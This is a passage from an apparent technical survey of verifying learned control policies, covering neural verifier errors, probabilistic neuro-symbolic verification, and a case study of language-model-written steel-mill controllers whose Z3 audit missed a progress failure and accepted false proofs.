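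The networks in the first two rows weaken the case for evolved rules. They take a few measurements with clear meanings, such as distance and speed, so a person can state what must never happen and a tool can often prove that it never does. A readable policy for the same task would be easier to understand, but it would not be the only kind that can be verified.

For images, even the specification is hard to write, because nobody has a formula for "this image shows a 2". The statement about p5, p6 and p8 therefore can't be written for a network that goes directly from eight images to a decision. Most image specifications instead require that small changes to the pixels of one particular image don't change the answer. With evolved rules, a person can write a specification in terms of concepts, although the step from pixels to concepts still needs checking.

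Verification tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN made one such error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of those problems had already removed images with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Rounding is another problem, because many methods assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. As a long-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

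An older way around these difficulties is to verify a simpler policy instead of the network. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts decision trees from trained policies so that the trees can be formally verified. A tree with ordinary threshold tests divides the inputs into one box per leaf and gives the same action throughout each box. A tree with 50 leaves therefore has only 50 cases to check, although verifying a controller also requires a model of how each action changes the next input. The proof applies only to the tree, which may behave differently from the original network, so the tree has to make the decisions.

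### From the images to the decision

In the system of Thoma and colleagues, a proof about the rules applies to the network's readings of the images. It can't be relied on for the images themselves if the network misreads them or has learned to read each of the two digits as the other.

Suppose the network reads each digit correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent. All eight readings are then right with probability 0.995⁸, or about 96%. Even without independence, the chance of at least one error is at most 8 × 0.5% = 4%.

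The proof by cases gives a better guarantee because it depends on only three of the eight readings, p5, p6 and p8. By the same reasoning, all three are right at least 98.5% of the time.

The rules also show which errors are dangerous. If the network misreads p8, the policy concludes h only when p7 reads as true. If it misreads p5 or p6, the policy concludes h only when p1 to p4 all read as false. If errors are independent and the remaining atoms are equally likely to be true or false, the system would violate the specification in about 0.3% of the cases the specification covers. This calculation is possible only because the network's concepts are named.

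These percentages are averages over images like those in the test. If most of the errors came from one person's handwriting, the specification could fail far more often for that person.

A neural verifier can give a firmer guarantee for a particular row of images. The translator turns each output into "true" or "false", so the verifier only has to prove that no small change to the images of p5, p6 and p8 can move their outputs across the threshold between the two. The proof by cases covers the rest. Current tools can easily handle each neural check, because it involves one small image and one small network. Nobody appears to have tried this on an evolved policy.

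Other systems calculate with the probabilities instead of converting them to true or false. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to verify such a system as a whole. The method compiles the system's rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, like the one used for the semantic loss. It then attaches the circuit to the network's outputs and runs an ordinary neural network verifier on the combination.

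The formula given earlier for the five-rule target shows how this works:

P(h) = (1 − q1)(1 − q2)(1 − q3)(1 − q4)(1 − r) + r × q7 × (1 − q8)

where r = (1 − q5)(1 − q6). Take a row of images in which only p7 and p8 are true. Suppose the verifier has shown that, for all permitted changes to the images, the outputs for true atoms stay above 0.9 and those for false atoms stay below 0.1. Then r is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first term is at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the second at most 0.1, so P(h) can't exceed 0.29.

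This limit is slightly too high because the first term is largest when r is 0.81 and the second when r is 1, and r can't be both. The true maximum is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.271. Methods that work this way are fast, and overestimating the limit never makes them prove something false, but it can stop them from proving something true. Finding the exact limit can mean trying every combination of the atoms' highest and lowest probabilities. Eight atoms have only 256 combinations, but each further atom doubles the number.

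Manginas and colleagues compared the two approaches on adding handwritten digits, with very small changes to the images. The table shows the share of sums for which each approach proved that the answer couldn't change.

| Digits added | Exact limits for the rules | Approximate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 76.7% |

Approximation was much faster than the exact approach and only slightly less accurate. With changes ten times larger, the exact approach couldn't verify a single sum of five digits in 72 hours. A solver that checked the digit network without any rules took more than five minutes per image.

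The results for real images were much weaker. The test used frames from a car's dashboard camera and two networks, one that recognised red lights and cars ahead and one that chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required the car to brake for either. The method took about 0.09 seconds per frame. It proved that the rules would hold in 97% of frames when each pixel value could change by 0.00001, in 83% at 0.0001, and in none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even a change of 0.001 is too small for the camera to record, since one brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.004. The rules may still have held in some of the frames without a proof, because the method's limits become looser with every layer of the network.

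Earlier tools check networks together with ordinary program code. One of them, Vehicle, lets a person write a specification for both and translates it for a solver. Manginas and colleagues point out that such tools don't handle probabilistic reasoning and slow down badly on large networks. In its research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites recent work on situation-dependent statistical limits on perception errors. Such limits could suit an evolved policy whose detectors are, for example, reliable in daylight but not at night.

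### Rolling steel with verified code

The perception problem largely disappears when a policy works from measurements. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) searched for controllers for a simulated steel mill and then tried to prove them safe.

The mill flattens a hot slab in up to 25 passes between rollers. Before each pass, the controller chooses how many millimetres thinner to make the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The steel has to reach the right thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of the crystals in the metal), and the reward includes a penalty for every pass. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in most runs) wrote the controllers as short Python programs. In each iteration it proposed several strategies, chose one, wrote the code and received detailed results from eight scenarios.

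The researchers ran 52 separate searches with 730 iterations in total. The best controller, which only one search found, scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. Most searches did much worse, and the median was 30.4, partly because the researchers stopped many searches early.

Restarting the search therefore mattered. Half of the searches had found their best controller by the fourth iteration, but restarting after every iteration was inefficient. With a budget of 40 iterations, 40 single-iteration runs would reach an average best score of about 36, compared with 45 for the best mix of longer runs. Dividing the budget into runs of 10 to 20 iterations was close to optimal.

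Nobody can know the ideal run length in advance, so the researchers also tried a restart schedule by the computer scientist Michael Luby and colleagues. It mixes many short runs with a few long ones, with lengths in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Its expected time to success is provably within a logarithmic factor of the time needed with the best fixed length. One campaign of 160 iterations with this schedule reached 51.6. The same schedule might help Thoma and colleagues' stuck runs.

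### Several controllers instead of one

Siboni and colleagues kept 174 controllers for further tests, 18 from the search that had found the best one and 156 from the restart campaign. They tested these controllers on 81 new scenarios that varied one condition at a time, and on 42 shifted scenarios with conditions outside that range, such as thicker slabs or thinner targets.

They also built small portfolios of controllers. For each new job, the simulator runs every controller in the portfolio, and the mill uses the one with the highest score. Each controller added to a portfolio is the one that most improves on the existing members, so it may be a specialist that does poorly on average.

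| Controller | 81 held-out scenarios | 42 shifted scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 46.7 | 37.2 |
| Best single, from the best search | 60.6 | 41.8 |
| Portfolio of four, from the best search | 64.7 | 58.7 |
| Best single, from the restart campaign | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Portfolio of four, from the restart campaign | 61.7 | 59.9 |

The middle column gives the selected controllers' average scores on the half of the 81 scenarios not used to select them. This removes most of the luck that selection would otherwise add.

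The controller with the highest search score lost much of its lead under shifted conditions. It failed to finish five of the 42 jobs, while the hand-written controller failed on two. For very thin targets, it averaged −17.2 and the hand-written controller averaged 33.1. The portfolio from the same search failed on one job, and the portfolio from the restart campaign failed on none.

The same simulator chose and scored the controller for each job in the portfolios, so the choice was always right. If real steel behaved differently from the simulation, a mill could use the wrong controller.

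### What the audit proved

Every controller went through an automatic audit, which took a median of 0.05 seconds. The audit inspects the code for unsafe constructions, calculates the range of possible outputs, tries to prove specifications with Z3, and tests the remaining ones on 207 inputs. Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers:

- A pass never makes the slab thinner than the target.
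- A pass never takes off more than the mill's limit.
- The reduction is never negative.

These proofs show less about the controllers than the number suggests. Before each pass, the simulator supplies and enforces a list of permitted reductions. Z3 proves the three properties by showing that every reduction on the list satisfies them. A controller that never rolled any steel because it always asked for a reduction of zero would pass too.

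The properties also leave out other dangers because they cover the controller's choices but not the forces that result from them. The best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in the 81 scenarios, compared with four times for the hand-written one.

Other specifications were harder to prove. One required that a higher rolling force never lead to a higher speed. To check it, the audit made two copies of the program, gave them the same inputs except for the force, and searched for a case where the copy with the higher force rolled faster. Z3 proved this property for 45 controllers and found counterexamples for two. It couldn't translate enough of the code in the other 127, so the audit used tests instead. Those tests also showed that 53% of all the controllers never changed the speed in response to force or temperature.

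### Safe but stuck

The best controller's failures came from a tiny rounding difference. In one job, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. When the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, 3.400015 mm still had to be removed. Permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest was 3.4 mm. The program had a rule for finishing the slab in one pass, but the rule applied only if the amount left to remove was no more than the largest permitted reduction, and here it was 0.000015 mm more.

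The program then used a different rule and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so nothing changed, and the controller repeated the same output until it ran out of passes. It never violated a safety property.

The audit included no progress property. A progress property requires that something useful eventually happens, whereas a safety property requires that something bad never happens. The audit would have exposed the fault if it had also required the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill permits a 1 mm pass.

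The 2 mm target lay outside the proofs' input range, which started at 5 mm, but the same fault occurs inside that range. With a target of 5 mm, the controller sets a reduction of 2.0 mm when the slab is 7.00 mm thick, but only 0.7 mm when it is 7.05 mm thick. Checking the progress property within the original range would have found this fault.

### Errors in the audit itself

When Siboni and colleagues first ran the audit on all 174 controllers, it falsely reported violations for 22 of them because the test program's lists of permitted actions differed from the simulator's. Another part of the audit crashed on two controllers.

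False proofs were more serious. When the program that translated Python for Z3 couldn't translate a line, it sometimes kept an old value and continued. For the best controller, it assumed that the reduction was always zero. Z3 then "proved" that the controller never makes a smaller reduction on a thicker slab, which the example with 7.00 mm and 7.05 mm disproves. The audit had accepted such false proofs for 63 controllers. After the correction, Z3 could no longer prove the property for any of them.

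In another check, the audit compared a fixed formula with itself instead of analysing each controller, so all 174 passed. The corrected check proved the property for only 98. The researchers found and fixed these errors before publishing their final results, and they now test the translator on such cases.

Similar errors could occur in an audit of evolved logical rules, but the translation is much simpler because a prioritised list contains only atoms, "and", "not" and an order, while Python has loops, arrays and helper functions. If there are few atoms, a program can also check the solver's answer by trying every context.

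### Verifying other policies written as code

Many researchers cite verification as an advantage of readable policies but do not verify their own. Guo and colleagues, for example, write that their 59-line Lunar Lander program can be formally verified but report no proof. A proof that the spacecraft lands safely would need a model of its physics as well as the program.

Methods for verifying ordinary software can work directly on policies written as code. If a policy includes a neural network, these methods would help verify the rules but not how the network processes an image.

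Even the best tools still need good specifications. Many security properties, such as never reading memory outside an array, apply to almost any program. But the progress property for the steel mill depended on knowing that the simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, and the researchers wrote it down only after a controller had failed.
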